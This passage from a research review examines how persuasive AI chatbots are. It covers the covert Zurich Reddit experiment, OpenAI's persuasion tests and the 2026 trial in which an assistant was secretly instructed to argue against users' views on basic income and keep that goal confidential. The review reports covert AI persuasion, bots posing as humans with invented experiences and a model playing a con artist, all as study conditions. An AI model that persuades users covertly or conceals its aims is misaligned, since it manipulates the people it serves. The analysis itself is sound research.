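Sen and colleagues also require researchers to show that no alternative would provide equivalent knowledge in validity, scale and realism. This protection is weak because nothing is quite as realistic as secretly persuading strangers, so almost any secret experiment could pass. A better test is to compare the alternatives with what the proposed design can deliver. The Zurich team randomized only the type of AI comment, and researchers can compare those types with paid volunteers. They would lose some realism, but the secret experiment was too imprecise to settle even whether personalization helped.

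The medical analogy has a deeper problem when applied to secret experiments, because people in challenge trials volunteer knowing that doctors will infect them. Sen and colleagues recommend consent wherever possible, but they depart from their own medical model by allowing waivers for online studies. The closest equivalent to a challenge trial is Costello and colleagues' experiment, in which adults agreed to talk to a chatbot that might mislead them and then had a second conversation to correct the damage.

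## Studying an online forum from its archive or with its permission

Researchers were studying persuasion on r/changemyview years before the Zurich experiment, mostly by reading what its users had already written. This method deceives nobody, but researchers can't control who argues with whom. Experiments run with permission from a forum or its users give them some of that control.

### Similar replies to the same post

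Tan and colleagues matched each challenger who earned a delta with another from the same discussion who earned none and whose opening reply used the most similar words. They compared replies within discussions because some posters hold their views loosely, so whatever their critics write will look persuasive. Comparing all replies that earned a delta with all those that didn't would confuse good arguments with easily persuaded posters.

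To measure similarity, they removed very common words such as "the" and then counted the distinct words that remained:

**similarity = words in both replies ÷ words in either reply**

If one reply has 60 distinct words, the other has 80, and they share 20, the similarity is 20/120, or about 0.17.

One example concerns a poster who thought drivers should choose their own speed as long as they weren't reckless. One challenger asked who would decide what counts as reckless and how insurers would determine fault. Another, who got the delta, described roads where one driver goes 35 miles an hour and the next wants to go 65.

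Tan's team left out discussions with fewer than ten challengers and opening replies of fewer than 50 words, since many replies that short only ask for clarification. They also required at least three failed attempts before the poster's last reply, to make sure the poster had seen enough counterarguments. This gave them 3,456 pairs for finding patterns and 807 later pairs for checking them.

A statistical model then predicted which reply in each pair had won, where random guessing would be right half the time. Using length alone, the model was right about 60% of the time for opening replies, because longer ones tend to win. Using a set of measures of how far a reply's wording overlapped with the original post, it was right 65% of the time. Winning replies used more words that the poster had not used, more links and calmer language. The overlap measures worked almost as well after the researchers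 cut the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one, so length can't fully explain the result. New words and links probably mean new information, which fits what Hackenburg and colleagues later found about persuasive chatbots.

These are only correlations, and Tan and colleagues don't claim to explain what causes them. A challenger who adds a link may also know more about the subject. The matching keeps vocabulary roughly constant, but it doesn't control for the challenger's skill or the quality of the reasoning. The researchers also wanted to match on length, but they had too few replies.

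Matching on similar words can also pair two replies that make the same point. The poster may reward the first and see no reason to reward the second, which then counts as a failure although it was just as good. This can't explain most of the losses, since the order of arrival predicted the winner in only 54% of pairs, but it adds noise and favors quick writers. The pairs also can't show how often people change their minds, because the researchers chose each pair to include a reply that succeeded.

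A variant of the method could improve the Zurich team's comparison between AI and people, which was weakened because human comments cluster on busy posts. Someone with the moderators' archive of AI comments could pair each one with a human reply made to the same post at about the same time, and compare how many deltas each group received. This would require no new deception, but it would not recover the deleted posts, and some of the "human" replies might come from other people's bots. Tan and colleagues did not have the bot problem because their data end in 2015.

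### OpenAI's ChangeMyView test

OpenAI turned the forum's archive into a test of its own models. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, the safety report for a model released in January 2025, sets out the steps:

1. Collect old posts from r/changemyview, such as one arguing that guests should take their shoes off by default.
2. Collect persuasive replies that people wrote, as a baseline.
3. Have a model write its own reply to each post.
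4. Show human raters a post with either a human's or a model's reply, and ask them to grade how persuasive the reply is from 1 to 5.
5. Gather 3,000 ratings and compare the two sets of scores.

The result is a percentile, the probability that a randomly chosen model reply gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI would have called a score well above the 95th clearly superhuman. The last published scores appear to be those in OpenAI's *deep research system card* from February 25, 2025. The system card placed deep research, a system that searches the web and writes long reports, in the same range as the earlier models.

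OpenAI's baseline was probably harder to beat than the Zurich team's. OpenAI collected "persuasive" human replies, presumably ones that had earned deltas, whereas the Zurich team compared its comments with people's direct replies in general.

But the raters were not the people who held the views. A rater who has always kept her shoes on indoors may give top marks to a reply that would not change the poster's mind. OpenAI did not ask whether anyone's opinion had changed, and Chen and colleagues warn that ratings of persuasiveness rarely track measured effects.

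The percentile also doesn't show the size of the difference. If every human reply scored 3 and every model reply scored 4, the models would be at the 100th percentile with a one-point advantage. Ties must be common on a five-point scale, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it counts them. The models may also have read the archived discussions during training, including the winning replies. In the deep research card, OpenAI flags that risk for several other public tests, but not for this one.

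Researchers could easily run a better version by recruiting people who already agree with an archived post, asking how strongly they agree, showing them one randomly chosen reply, and asking again. This would be an ordinary survey experiment with consent, on topics that people chose to argue about, and it should cost little more than paying raters.

### Persuasion testing after April 2025

Two days after the deep research card, OpenAI (2025) published one for GPT-4.5 with no ChangeMyView score. The card reported only two games between AI models. In one, the tested model plays a con artist who tries to get money from GPT-4o, which plays someone who has just received $100. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of games, partly by asking for as little as $2 or $3. In the other game, it tricked GPT-4o into saying a secret word 72% of the time. No human takes part in either game, so the results are even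 weaker evidence about public opinion than the raters' judgments.

In both February system cards, OpenAI wrote that it was reconsidering how it assessed persuasion. It argued that real-world risk also depends on how content "is personalized, distributed at scale, and presented to people over time." This is a sound criticism of its own test, which measured neither exposure nor uptake. In the deep research card, OpenAI even used distribution to play down the danger, arguing that a propagandist would prefer a cheaper, faster and less wordy model.

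OpenAI then stopped requiring tests for persuasion risks before a release. Its Preparedness Framework, which governs those tests, had previously included persuasion, and recent models had reached the "medium" risk level, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The version of April 15, 2025 covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion."

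The same document has a second list, of "research categories" such as nuclear risk, which also omits persuasion. OpenAI promises to develop better tests for these categories and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible.

OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory matter.

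The decision is defensible as a rule for when to hold back a model, since a persuasive essay is unlikely to kill thousands of people. But the public no longer gets a persuasion score with each major release, and rules and investigations don't replace one. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave framework ratings for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI was rewriting the framework again by August, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links this to a model that had come close to a critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

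### An experiment the moderators agreed to

Archives can't show what would have happened if someone had posted a different reply. Researchers have to intervene to find that out, and some have done so on Reddit with the moderators' agreement.

For *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms in 2,190 online science discussions* (2019), J. Nathan Matias, founder of the Citizens and Technology Lab, worked with the moderators of r/science, which then had 13 million subscribers. Software randomly chose which of the 2,190 discussions would open with a notice of the forum's rules. The notice increased newcomers' likelihood of following the rules by over 8 percentage points and their participation by 70% on average. Moderators could see the notice when they judged which comments broke the rules. This may have affected the result for rule-following, but it seems unlikely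 to explain the increase in participation.

Individual readers did not consent to this experiment. It was acceptable because the people responsible for the forum had agreed to it, and because the notice was true and they could have posted it anyway. An AI that argues with people about their views is more intrusive, so it calls for individual consent as well.

On r/changemyview, the moderators could make an exception to their AI ban for one clearly labeled account and announce the study to everyone. Posters willing to hear from the account would tag their posts, and it would reply to a random half of these posters. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future guidelines require consulting the community, disclosing AI authorship and banning false identities, and this design would meet all three conditions. The moderators say they would have refused the Zurich experiment, but nobody has reported asking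 them about a study like this.

The main result would be the difference between the two groups in the share of posters who gave a delta to anyone, human or AI. The Zurich experiment had no such comparison group.

It would also take a long time. Suppose 30% of posters give a delta without AI, about the rate that Tan and colleagues found in busier discussions, and the AI raises this to 35%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, researchers would need roughly 1,400 posters in each group. The forum had about 650 discussions a month in the period that Tan's team searched for patterns. At that pace, the study would take more than four months if every poster volunteered, and over a year if a third did. The volunteers would probably also be friendlier to AI than the rest of the forum.

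### Changing a feed for one person at a time

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment they ran on X without the platform's cooperation. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 consenting users installed a browser extension, a small program that can change how a website appears on their own computer. For ten days, a language model picked out posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party, and the extension moved those posts up or down in the feed.

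People who saw fewer such posts felt warmer toward the other party, and people who saw more felt colder, in each case by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale. A chatbot conversation produces a larger shift, about 9 points, although the two studies measured different attitudes. But participants saw these posts in their own feed and could scroll past them, so the 2-point shifts already include the effect of inattention.

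Researchers could adapt the extension to study AI persuasion by having it place a labeled AI reply under some of the posts a participant reads. Nobody else would see the reply, so the study would avoid the hardest ethical problem of the Zurich experiment, which was that debriefing could not reach onlookers. The extension could also record whether the reply appeared on the participant's screen, so that researchers could estimate exposure separately from the effect on people who were exposed.

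This method can't reproduce a public argument, because other users can't answer a comment they can't see. People who let researchers rearrange their feed are also unlikely to be typical users of X. And if the extension made the AI's replies look like a real stranger's, participants would need to agree beforehand to some deception.

### Accounts that admit to being bots

Experiments in which an openly artificial account argues with people on a live platform are hard to find. The nearest recent case seems to be *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026). It took place on Reddit and involved no arguing. An account whose profile began "I'm a bot, beep boop" gave users awards for their contributions. Other accounts that ran on the same software also gave awards but passed for human.

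The researchers did not ask for consent. They acknowledged deceiving users in two ways, by using fake humans and by giving reasons for each award that had nothing to do with what the user had written. They also decided not to debrief people by private message because users would be unlikely to remember the award. This is a poor excuse, since the message could have linked to it. An honest version of the study would drop the fake humans and compare the declared bot with no award. It would measure the bot's effect but could no longer isolate the effect of being known as a bot.

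*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) came closer to studying persuasion but did not use a public forum. Participants joined small groups on a research platform and discussed for ten minutes whether healthcare should use AI. In some groups, a chatbot introduced arguments that nobody had raised. The researchers randomly varied its name, from "Alex" to "Alex (Moderator)" and, in a second trial, "Alex (AI Moderator)" or "Alex (AI Participant)". The bot broadened the discussion even when its name disclosed that it was an AI. Hearing more arguments doesn't necessarily change people's minds, but a forum could use the same method to test different forms of disclosure.

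### What people do when they know it is an AI

The Zurich researchers thought the experiment would work only if people were unaware of the persuasion. If so, the labeled designs would measure the wrong thing. Several experiments have tested part of this claim by changing what people believe about the source while keeping everything else the same.

Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had about 1,600 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw a label attributing the message to an expert AI model, some saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, even though 94.6% of the people who saw one believed it.

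A small penalty could still have gone undetected. If individual changes in opinion had a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two groups of this size would have a margin of error of about ±2.4 points, or a quarter of the whole effect.

A study of conversations found the same result. Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs...*, had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief with a chatbot that argued against it. They told some participants that the chatbot was an AI and others that it was a human expert. Confidence in the beliefs fell by similar amounts in both groups.

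Earlier evidence looks less favorable to labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* reviews one study in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI, and another in which people preferred vaccine messages that appeared to come from human authorities. In a third, people rated an advice source as less competent once they knew it was an AI, but were just as willing to use the advice. These labels mostly affected what people thought of a message or its source. Gallegos and colleagues and Boissin and colleagues measured belief change itself, which is what matters here, and found that labels did not clearly reduce it.

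Telling people that a model is biased against their party does weaken persuasion, and seems to weaken it more than telling them that the source is an AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT for three rounds about an economic misconception they held. Some first read a short message stating that the model was biased against their party. The conversation changed their minds 28% less than it did for people who had read a neutral message.

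The wording of a consent form may therefore affect the result. "An AI will reply to you" is probably harmless, while "an AI will argue for the other party" may not be. But even a 28% loss leaves most of the effect in place. Disclosure would still be feasible, though researchers would need 1/0.72², or 1.9 times, as many participants to detect the weaker effect equally well, because the required sample size is proportional to the inverse square of the effect.

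Some arguments for secrecy are stronger than the one these experiments tested. The experiments all showed the message to study participants, but readers on a forum may skip a comment because it is labeled. The label would then reduce uptake even if it made no difference to those who kept reading. Researchers can legitimately measure that loss when they study companies and campaigns that disclose their AI, but a labeled experiment would underestimate the reach of a propagandist who doesn't.

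Labels would also defeat some tactics completely. Many of the Zurich comments relied on invented experiences, and no reader would believe a labeled AI's memories of working in a shelter. The finding on policy messages therefore doesn't carry over to invented testimony. Researchers would have to deceive people to measure how well invented testimony works, but they could recruit volunteers who agree to some deception and debrief them afterward.

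Finally, none of these experiments varied whether people knew they were being studied. That knowledge could make them read more carefully or agree more readily, regardless of the label. Researchers can reduce this effect without hiding the study by letting people use a chatbot for ordinary purposes over several weeks and not telling them when it will try to persuade them.

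## Eight weeks with a secretly persuasive chatbot and consenting users

In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues ran a study of this kind to test the fear that a company could quietly instruct a popular assistant to push a political view. A change to hidden instructions had once led xAI's chatbot Grok to bring up South African politics unprompted. Survey experiments can't test this because their participants sit down to discuss politics, while someone who opens an assistant to rewrite an email does not.

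### An assistant with a hidden instruction

The team built its own chatbot service, with web search, voice and saved conversations, so that people could use it much like a commercial one. The service used DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, by default, and users could switch to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 for harder tasks.

Between late June and mid-July, the team emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 of them enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. They used the service for about four weeks and earned small sums for weekly surveys and set tasks. In early August, the researchers took 3,160 people who had stayed active and sorted them into blocks of 20 with similar views, trust in the service and habits of use. Within each block, they randomly assigned people to one of three groups:

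- 1,106 people kept the unmodified assistant.
- 1,422 people got an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their view on universal basic income (UBI).
- 632 people kept the unmodified assistant but had one openly persuasive chat about UBI as part of the final survey.

The assistant had a hidden instruction to watch for conversations that touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare. When one did, it was to "gently guide the conversation" with one or two sentences about UBI, at most once per conversation and only if they fit. Supporters of UBI heard objections to it, and opponents heard arguments for it. The few neutral participants heard one side, chosen at random.

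The researchers struggled to make the assistant argue both sides equally often. With the first draft of the instruction, it raised UBI in 8 of 40 test conversations when told to argue for it and 2 of 40 when told to argue against it. The researchers then used software to refine the wording, which brought the rates in new tests to 30% and 23%. But in the first week of real use, 29% of the people assigned arguments for UBI had encountered the topic, compared with 16% of those assigned arguments against it. Because most participants supported UBI, most of them had the assistant that argued against it, which raised the topic less often.

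Exposure grew slowly until the researchers made two changes to the service to create openings for UBI. On September 9, they added a lead story to its daily news digest, and a week later they added suggested conversation starters. All three groups got the same changes, so the comparison between them stayed fair, but the researchers could no longer measure how often such openings arise by themselves. By the end, about 60% of the people with the modified assistant had encountered UBI at least once.

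### What participants agreed to and what they didn't know

All participants gave informed consent at the start. The consent form described the study's length, the pay and the possibility of exposure to persuasive information. It evidently did not reveal the topic of the persuasion, and the assistant's instructions marked its goal as confidential.

This is close to authorized deception, but participants agreed to less than the term implies. Someone who reads that she may see persuasive information might expect a political leaflet in one of the surveys, rather than an assistant that looks up which side she is on and argues the other one while she asks about her tax return. A franker consent form could have warned that the assistant itself might sometimes try to change participants' minds, without revealing when or about what.

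Ethics boards at Yale and Columbia deemed the study exempt from most of the Common Rule's requirements. Velez and colleagues do not give the boards' reasons. The boards most likely relied on the exemption for benign interventions on consenting adults, since a sentence or two about an economic policy is harmless. That exemption also requires an intervention to be brief, so the boards may have judged each exchange separately rather than the full eight weeks.

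The paper mentions no debriefing either, though there may have been one. It would have been easy to arrange, because the researchers had everyone's contact details and were already sending them surveys. They had planned a second final survey four weeks after the first, which would have been a good reason to delay a debriefing, but they canceled it.

Participants also gave up some privacy, because the researchers had a dashboard that displayed transcripts. Participants held 202,521 conversations during the eight weeks. The team used its access partly for safety, with software that alerted it to sensitive or dangerous exchanges. Still, the burdens fell on people who had agreed to take part, and nobody else read the persuasive messages. The assistant also did not pose as a human with an invented past.

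### A tenth of the effect

At the end, participants answered three questions about UBI, and the researchers combined the answers into one score. Movement toward the side the assistant had argued for counted as positive.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from zero to 0.069. The reported p-value, the probability of a result at least this large if the hidden instruction had no effect, is 0.025. This is from a one-sided test, which can detect movement only in the intended direction. The researchers registered that choice in advance, so it is legitimate, but a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.05, right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The trial therefore barely distinguishes the effect from zero. It provides better evidence about the effect's maximum size, because anything much above 0.07 is unlikely.

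The openly persuasive chat moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also divided the answers into support and everything else, and reported the two results as 1 and 21 percentage points. This makes the gap look twice as wide, but the tenfold gap is the better summary because the percentage points depend on where the researchers drew the dividing line, which the registered plan did not specify.

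Both models persuaded people in a test before the launch, so the result can't be explained by their being poor at arguing. The team recruited 1,000 people on Prolific and had some of them chat with one of the two models about UBI. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, DeepSeek moved them by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, likewise found Claude models the most persuasive of the seven they tested. But only 28% of participants in the trial ever switched to Claude, so most of the hidden persuasion probably came from DeepSeek, the less persuasive model.

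Even DeepSeek's 0.56 on Prolific is well above the 0.36 from the open chat in the trial. People who take surveys for a living may be easier to persuade than voters recruited by email, as critics of survey experiments suspect. But the researchers did not design the two chats to compare samples, so other differences between them could also explain the gap.

### Where the other nine-tenths went

The small effect could mean that few people heard the arguments, or that the arguments had little effect on those who did. Dividing the intent-to-treat effect by the rise in exposure estimates the complier effect, which helps separate these explanations.

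The researchers counted someone as exposed if the assistant had argued its assigned side at least once. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised that share by 51 percentage points. This is lower than the 60% who encountered UBI because the assistant sometimes mentioned the policy without clearly taking a side. The calculation is then:

**effect on people reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations**

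Reaching everyone would have roughly doubled the effect, from 0.034 to 0.07. The open chat's effect of 0.36 is still about five times larger. So missing exposure explains a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and a weaker effect on the people reached explains the remaining factor of about five.

This division depends on two assumptions. The first is that the hidden instruction changed opinions only through conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side. That isn't quite true if a hedged mention of UBI also moved people, or if the instruction subtly changed replies about taxes that never named the policy, and in either case 0.07 would be too high. The second is that the instruction didn't prevent anyone from hearing arguments they would otherwise have heard. This is a safe assumption, because under 1% of people with the unmodified assistant heard the assigned side.

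The factor of two is fairly precise because the researchers could count exposure in their logs, but the factor of five is much less certain. The interval for the effect on people reached runs from zero to 0.136, and if the effect were 0.136, the open chat would be less than three times as strong.

Velez and colleagues attribute the weak effect to how short the messages were. In a typical conversation that raised UBI, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. But the people the assistant reached had an average of 2.7 persuasive conversations, which suggests about 150 words on UBI over the eight weeks. That is around 70% of the number in the open chat, yet the effect was only about a fifth as large.

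So the number of words can't be the whole explanation. Someone who has asked about overtime pay may skim a remark about basic income. In the open chat, she has to think about the policy and hears answers to her own objections. Many of the remarks were also days or weeks old by the time anyone asked about them.

### How much had faded by the final survey

The comparison so far favors the open chat, because participants gave their opinions immediately after it. To examine this, Velez and colleagues looked separately at the respondents, about a quarter of the total, who had an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before they answered the final survey.

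| What the researchers measured | Effect (SD) | Effect on people reached (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden persuasion, all respondents | 0.034 | 0.068 |
| Hidden persuasion, opening within 7 days | 0.059 | 0.087 |
| Hidden persuasion, opening within 24 hours | 0.099 | 0.14 |
| One open chat, measured at once | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Among people with a very recent opening, the open chat had only about two and a half times the effect of hidden persuasion. If that figure is right, about half of the fivefold difference arises because the effect fades, and the rest because a passing remark is less persuasive.

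The pattern looks like ordinary forgetting. Subtracting the smaller groups from the larger ones gives a rough effect of 0.04 for people whose last opening came between one and seven days before the survey. It gives no detectable effect for people who had no opening that week. The effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in survey experiments also faded within months.

However, the researchers chose these groups after seeing the main result, and the groups are not random. Someone who talked to an assistant about money the day before a survey may, for example, be going through a layoff and be more open to arguments about income than someone who didn't. With 623 people in the 24-hour group, the estimate of 0.099 also has a margin of error of about ±0.07.

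The team canceled the second survey because the first effect was so small, but that survey would also have shown how quickly the effect of the open chat faded. If most of the 0.36 was gone after a month or two, an assistant that keeps returning to a subject might eventually match the effect of a one-time conversation.

### More openings without more persuasion

If hidden persuasion works, people who hear more of it should change their views more. To test this, the researchers reran each participant's conversations from the first four weeks with the hidden instruction switched on and counted how often the assistant brought up UBI. These counts predicted later exposure, with the top third averaging 1.87 persuasive conversations each and the bottom third 0.78.

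The effect on opinions was no larger among people with more predicted openings. This test was too weak to show that the message did little for those who received it, though Velez and colleagues treat the result as a sign of that. If persuasion rose in proportion to the number of conversations, the effect would be about 0.05 in the top third and 0.02 in the bottom third. That difference of 0.03 is smaller than the chance variation in such a comparison, so the researchers would probably have missed it.

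The researchers also grouped people by how many openings they had during the eight weeks. The share the assistant reached rose from 18% in the lowest third to 70% in the highest, but the effect again did not visibly rise. This comparison has the same problem as the first, because people who often talk about money may also have firmer opinions about economic policy, which would hide a real benefit of repetition.

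So the trial doesn't settle whether the effects of repeated messages add up, which is one of the main things survey experiments can't show. It provides only weak evidence about familiarity, the other reason survey experiments might understate persuasion. People who trusted the service before the persuasion began moved by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

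### An earlier test that worked better

The paper's appendix describes a pilot that fits poorly with the title's claim that hidden persuasion "has little effect". For nine days in July, before the main trial, the researchers randomly assigned each of the 4,423 enrolled participants to one of two assistants. When social media came up, one assistant argued that it benefits mental health and the other gave a balanced account, and neither disclosed its instructions.

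In a survey during the pilot, people with the one-sided assistant were 0.168 standard deviations more favorable to social media than people with the balanced one. That is five times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion about UBI. The difference fell to 0.10 three weeks later and to 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, about nine weeks after the instructions were removed.

Velez and colleagues don't report how many people discussed social media in those nine days, so this effect can't be split between those who did and those who didn't, as the other one was. The number was probably high, because if only a third had done so, the effect on them would have been about 0.5 standard deviations, larger than the effect of the open chat about UBI.

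The instructions may also explain much of the difference. The UBI assistant could add only one or two sentences, while the social media assistant could argue at length. It had instructions to use the strongest evidence for benefits, mention no harms unless asked, and steer web searches toward favorable sources. Participants had also raised the topic themselves, so they presumably wanted to hear about it.

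The pilot is weaker evidence than the main trial because the researchers did not register it in advance and the survey took place while the instructions were still active. The comparison assistant also talked about the harms of social media, so some of the gap could come from it making people more worried. Still, thousands of people took part, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The result suggests that hidden persuasion can work fairly well when users bring up the topic and the assistant argues its case in full.

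The longest-lasting change was in beliefs about science. Eight weeks after the survey that first detected the effect, participants with the one-sided assistant were still less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, by about 0.1 standard deviations. This would be a clear harm if the belief they lost were true, but the researchers' own balanced instruction described the evidence as mixed, so some participants may have ended up closer to the truth.

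### What the earlier surveys added

An effect of 0.034 standard deviations is too small for most studies to detect. This study detected it, though only barely, because participants had agreed to answer questions before the persuasion started.

Suppose the researchers had only surveyed people once, at the end. They had answers from 1,154 people with the modified assistant and 1,412 in the other two groups combined, since both of those had used an unmodified assistant until the final survey. The standard error, a measure of how much an estimate varies by chance, would have been:

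**√(1/1,154 + 1/1,412) ≈ 0.040 standard deviations**

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side, so the result would have been 0.034 with an interval from about −0.04 to 0.11. Nobody could have told whether the assistant had persuaded people, done nothing or slightly put them off.

The actual standard error was 0.018. Most people's views on UBI barely change over a few months, so their earlier answers predict their later ones, and the researchers could subtract the part they could predict. What remains varies much less from person to person, and a small effect stands out more clearly. The formula is:

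**new standard error = old standard error × √(1 − share of variation predicted)**

The drop from 0.040 to 0.018 means that earlier answers and other background information predicted about 80% of the variation in final opinions. That figure is slightly too high, because the researchers scored movement by each person's starting side, which already narrows the spread. Without the earlier answers, they would have needed about 12,500 respondents instead of 2,566 to reach the same precision.

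In *10 Things to Know About Survey Design*, EGAP, a network of researchers who run field experiments, advises measuring the outcome at baseline because baseline measures often predict later ones very well. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017) showed in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* that a baseline survey, combined with other practices such as collecting answers online, can make experiments much cheaper, less prone to bias and easier to justify ethically. Joshua Kalla is also one of the three researchers behind the UBI trial.

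Researchers who persuade strangers in secret can rarely get these measurements. The Zurich team had no ratings of people's opinions from before it commented, and it lost more than half of its posts to deletion. In the UBI trial, 81% of each group answered the final survey, so dropouts are unlikely to have distorted the comparison. Consent therefore made this study more precise as well as more ethical, but it also made the participants less typical.

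### Users who noticed something

After eight weeks, people with the modified assistant agreed slightly more than people with the unmodified one that the service was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points on a five-point scale) and that it was biased (by 0.12 points). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend (by 0.13 points) or to keep using it (by 0.14 points).

Velez and colleagues infer that hidden persuasion would hurt a company's business by driving some customers away. The evidence is thin. They added these questions to their plan late and call the results exploratory, and all four differences are only just statistically significant after a correction for the number of questions. Trust in the service did not fall, and people sent about as many messages as those in the other groups. The message counts shouldn't reassure a company very much, because participants had a reason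 to stay: they earned $4 for every week in which they held at least ten conversations.

Their argument that stronger persuasion would be easier to notice has better support. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the open chat raised the impression of being persuaded by 1.55 standard deviations, twelve times as much as the hidden instruction did. Its effect on opinions was about ten times as large. By this rough measure, the hidden instruction was hardly less noticeable than the open chat relative to how much each persuaded.

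The researchers also generated openly persuasive replies to 437 real user messages and compared them with the hidden-persuasion replies, using a model trained to predict people's preferences. The model scored the hidden-persuasion reply higher in 67% of pairs, but no users compared the replies themselves.

Outsiders could also catch a company by regularly asking its chatbot the same questions and looking for new political content. Velez and colleagues recommend such audits, which would work best against an assistant that pushes everyone in the same direction. In their trial, the assistant argued for UBI with some people and against it with others, so an auditor who averaged the replies might have found little overall slant.

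### How far the result carries

The paper appeared on November 30, 2026, so other researchers have had almost no time to respond. It concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that persuasive chatbots pose to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into political arguments. In September, Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, had argued in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that turning persuasive ability into real-world influence may be harder than it looks.

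The trial's logs support this. The researchers chose UBI because it touches on everyday subjects. Everyday money and work topics made up 4.5% of conversations, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. The midterm elections came up in about 0.7%, even though the trial ended weeks before the vote. Despite the favorable topic and the changes to the service, the modified assistant raised UBI in only about 3.4% of its conversations. It did so in just 11% even of those that software had classified as offering an opening.

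Several features of the study probably made persuasion easier than it would be for a real company. Participants had a financial reason to keep talking. Few Americans have fixed views on UBI, and politicians from Donald Trump to Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, so party loyalty gives people little guidance. An assistant that argued for a presidential candidate would meet more resistance.

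Other features of the study reduced the effect. The most important was the instruction limiting the assistant to a remark or two. A company less worried about being caught could let the assistant argue at length, as in the social media pilot. It could also train the model to persuade, which this team did not do. Training would probably matter less, since the method Hackenburg and colleagues tested added little to the effect of leading commercial models.

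Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasion, and warnings can weaken persuasion considerably. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that telling people that AI models may have motives to persuade or manipulate them cut political persuasion by about half. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which disclosing a chatbot's persuasive purpose reduced the average shift from about 13 points to 6.3, while disclosing only that it was an AI made no difference.

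If the consent form had halved the effect too, hidden persuasion without the form would have moved people by about 0.07 standard deviations, still only a fifth of the open chat's effect. The form probably reduced the effect by less than half, because participants had read it weeks before the persuasion began. Participants in the open chat had also read the form, so it can explain the gap between the two effects only if it made people more resistant to passing remarks than to an open argument.

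Hidden persuasion can have a large effect on other choices even if its effect on political opinions is small. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book with a search engine or a chatbot, without telling them that a random fifth of the titles counted as sponsored. When the chatbot tried to persuade people, the rate at which they picked those titles nearly tripled. These people had come to choose a book, so every conversation gave the chatbot a chance to influence the choice, and most had no settled opinion to overcome. A voter who asks an assistant how to vote on an obscure ballot measure is in a similar position.

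An effect of 0.034 standard deviations could still matter if it reached everyone who uses a popular assistant, and Velez and colleagues note that shifts of this size could decide a close election. An openly persuasive chatbot would need to hold a full conversation with about one person in ten to move average opinion as far. A company that controls an assistant already has its users' attention, but a political campaign would have to persuade that many voters to start a conversation with its chatbot.

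## Election campaigns: how many voters will talk to a chatbot

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a growing number of campaigns tried to start conversations between chatbots and voters by text message. One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who is "personally pretty against AI", according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). These chatbots can talk to thousands of voters a day, record what the voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds.

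The company Convos sends mass texts for campaigns and trains each chatbot entirely on the candidate's website, past remarks or favorite talking points, Deseret News (2026) reports. Voters can text the same number again until the election. A person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when a voter answers, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and with roughly 50 by the summer of 2026.

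### How many people reply

The firms that sell these services publish the most figures on uptake, and they have an interest in reporting high ones. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond to his firm's texts. He also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. These statements could both be true if each voter received five or ten messages, or if many responses were too short to count as conversations.

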